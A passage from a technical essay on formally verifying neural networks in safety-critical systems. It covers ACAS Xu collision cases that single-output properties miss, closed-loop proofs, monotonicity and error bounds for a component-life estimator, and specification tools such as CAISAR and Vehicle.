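Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but fewer than one collision per ten batches when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no aircraft faster than 343 ft/s was in a collision, but the backward search found a collision involving an aircraft at 964 ft/s.

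### Why the single-output properties missed them

The verifier proved property 3 for every network to which the property applies, but the property takes effect too late to prevent a collision. When the aircraft are 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 ft sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 ft of each other regardless of the network's advisory.

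Property 5 applies even later, when the aircraft are at the same altitude and 250 to 400 ft apart, which is already a near mid-air collision by Bak and Tran's definition.

Whether the aircraft collide depends on the advice over the preceding minute or two and on how far they can turn in that time. Each of the ten properties constrains one output for one input and doesn't consider where the aircraft will be a second later. Local robustness has the same limitation, since a locally robust network can steadily advise a turn into the intruder's path.

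One of the collisions also shows a problem with the distance used in robustness checks. A few seconds before the collision, the system switches from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These values represent the same physical direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A perturbation set around −179 degrees would include −178 but not +179, so a robustness check there would not compare −179 with +179, even though the two directions are only 2 degrees apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

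### What closed-loop verification has achieved

Bak and Tran also proved safety for part of the operating domain. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, no path led to a collision. The proof took about 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and they found a collision using the original networks.

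An earlier proof for HCAS by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer (2019) could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, but it fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved safety for a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, though they made more idealized assumptions.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2023 comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance found that no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

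Properties of single outputs can exclude collisions if engineers derive them from the motion of the aircraft. Let *S* be a set of states that contains no collisions. Suppose that

for every state *s* in *S*, following the advice *N*(*s*) for one second leads to another state in *S*.

An encounter that starts in *S* then stays in *S*, so no collision occurs at any of the one-second steps. A safety margin can cover the time between steps. The condition concerns one piece of advice at a time, so a verifier for single networks can check it. Finding *S* is the difficult part, and it requires analyzing how both aircraft can move.

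*Reluplex* had already suggested combining its verifier with earlier work that looked for safe regions in an ACAS X table. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer took a similar approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), using a proof about the aircraft to derive properties the network had to satisfy. They proved that vertical collision-avoidance networks were safe for unlimited time in two scenarios, but found collisions in other scenarios.

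This is one answer to a complaint by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, that researchers verify models when they should verify whole systems. The paper adds that a system is safe only if all its components and interactions are. This is too strict, because a system can tolerate a component's errors if something downstream catches them, as GE argues for the runway system. In the ACAS Xu collisions, by contrast, the system fails even though its components have the properties that engineers proved.

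### Monotonicity and bounded error

Some requirements specify the direction in which an output must change. In *ForMuLA* (2023), a joint report on formal methods for machine learning, Collins Aerospace and EASA studied a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. More wear should never increase this estimate. If *x*′ shows at least as much wear as *x* on every sensor, the requirement is

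*F*(*x*′) ≤ *F*(*x*).

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which an output may move when an input changes, whereas standard robustness limits how far the output may move in either direction. Suppose a network's estimate of a part's remaining life rises from 300 to 305 hours when vibration increases by 10%. A robustness check that allows a change of 10 hours would pass this, although the estimate should not rise with vibration. The same check would fail a drop to 250 hours, which might be correct for a part that is wearing out quickly.

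Monotonicity does not make an estimate accurate, since a network that always answered "300 hours" would satisfy it. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the error. With *T*(*x*) as the true remaining life, the requirement might be

*T*(*x*) − 50 ≤ *F*(*x*) ≤ *T*(*x*) + 10,

where the limits of 50 and 10 hours are again invented. The upper limit is tighter because an overestimate could leave a failing part in service. The true life is known only for components that somebody has run until they failed, so a developer can test this requirement directly on relatively few inputs.

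Monotonicity can extend those few results to other inputs, as local robustness does in the original argument. Suppose the developer has two tested components:

| Component | True life | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly worn | 400 hours | 405 hours |
| More worn on every sensor | 380 hours | 375 hours |

For any component with wear between these two, a monotone network must give an estimate between 375 and 405 hours. If the true life also never rises with wear, it lies between 380 and 400 hours, so the estimate is at most 25 hours too high or too low. This satisfies the lower limit but not the upper one. To establish the whole requirement, the developer would need test components closer together in wear.

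The assumption about the true life replaces premise 3 and also needs checking. In some bearings, for example, vibration falls for a while as the edges of a defect wear smooth, so a lower reading does not always mean a longer life.

### When the requirement has no formula

Engineers can write requirements for ACAS Xu as formulas because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A formula that identified which pictures contain a pedestrian would be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

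Alberti and colleagues say researchers concentrate on local robustness because such formulas are hard to write for images and text, where local robustness still applies. It is a reasonable partial specification that works for any classifier and needs only examples, which the developer already has. If the network classifies a picture correctly and then gives a different answer after a change too small for a person to notice, the new answer is almost certainly wrong. Few other formulas about pixels identify errors so reliably.

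Alberti and colleagues argue that verification tools have become good at proving robustness but still cannot handle more complex properties. They attribute part of the problem to VNN-LIB, the standard format for describing properties to verifiers, which was designed with local robustness in mind. A VNN-LIB property specifies a range for each input to a single network and linear conditions on that network's outputs. ACAS Xu properties 3 and 5 fit this format, but a comparison between two networks does not. The newer format used in the 2026 verification competition partly removes this limitation.

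Sanjit Seshia and colleagues surveyed a much wider range of properties than robustness alone in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reasoning that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good.

The objection is persuasive for networks like the remaining-life estimator, where engineers can state better properties. For perception, engineers lack a definition of a pedestrian, and a more expressive format does not provide one, though the requirement does not have to be a formula about pixels.

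One alternative is to set limits on error rates for particular conditions. Gariel and colleagues think it is difficult or impossible to specify formally that a network performs well in any weather. They propose limits for particular situations, which avoid this problem because people label the test pictures, so nobody has to define an aircraft in terms of brightness values. The human performance limits measured by Hu and colleagues can help decide which conditions the requirement should include.

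Another approach is to write the formula for the whole system. "The car stops before it reaches the pedestrian" involves only positions and speeds. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, needs 15 m to stop, and has a camera that takes 10 pictures a second. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car must start braking within 15 m, or one second. Ignoring other delays, the network can therefore miss the pedestrian in at most about 10 pictures in a row. This limit is derived from the safety of the car, as premise 7 requires.

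Engineers can write a complete specification if they can model how the camera forms its pictures. A program can then render a picture from a known position *s*, and the network must recover *s* to within a stated error for every *s* in the domain. Gariel and colleagues cite one group that fully verified a vision network this way, but they consider the method impractical for detecting aircraft because it would require a full model of the world in front of the camera.

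### What specification languages add

CAISAR, the platform developed by Alberti and colleagues, lets engineers write properties in a richer language and translates them for nine existing verification tools. One of its examples compares two networks *F* and *G*, each with five inputs:

for every *x* with all values between 0 and 1, |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| ≤ 0.125.

If *F* is the network that the engineers analysed and *G* is a version compressed for the aircraft's computer, this property supports premise 6. It covers the whole input range and needs no reference inputs. CAISAR can combine both networks and the subtraction into one larger network, so that an ordinary verifier can check whether the output stays between −0.125 and 0.125. In another example, the output of one network feeds into a second, which must give the right class, so the property covers a small system instead of a single component.

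The language can also describe the processing of an input before it reaches the network. Developers usually rescale inputs, often in separate code that the verifier never receives. Suppose a distance of *ρ* feet enters a network as (*ρ* − 20,000) ÷ 60,000. Property 3's range of 1,500 to 1,800 ft then becomes roughly −0.308 to −0.303. If an engineer converts these numbers by hand and uses an outdated scale, the verifier may prove the property for the wrong distances. Alberti and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the written property and the one the verifier checks. When the specification includes the rescaling, an engineer can write the property in feet, and a reviewer can compare it directly with the requirement.

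Vehicle, another specification language, addresses the same gap. Once a verifier has proved a property, Vehicle can also export it to a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Engineers can then use the property as one step in a proof about the whole system, such as one that a car stays on the road. This supports premise 7 much as properties derived from the motion of aircraft do.
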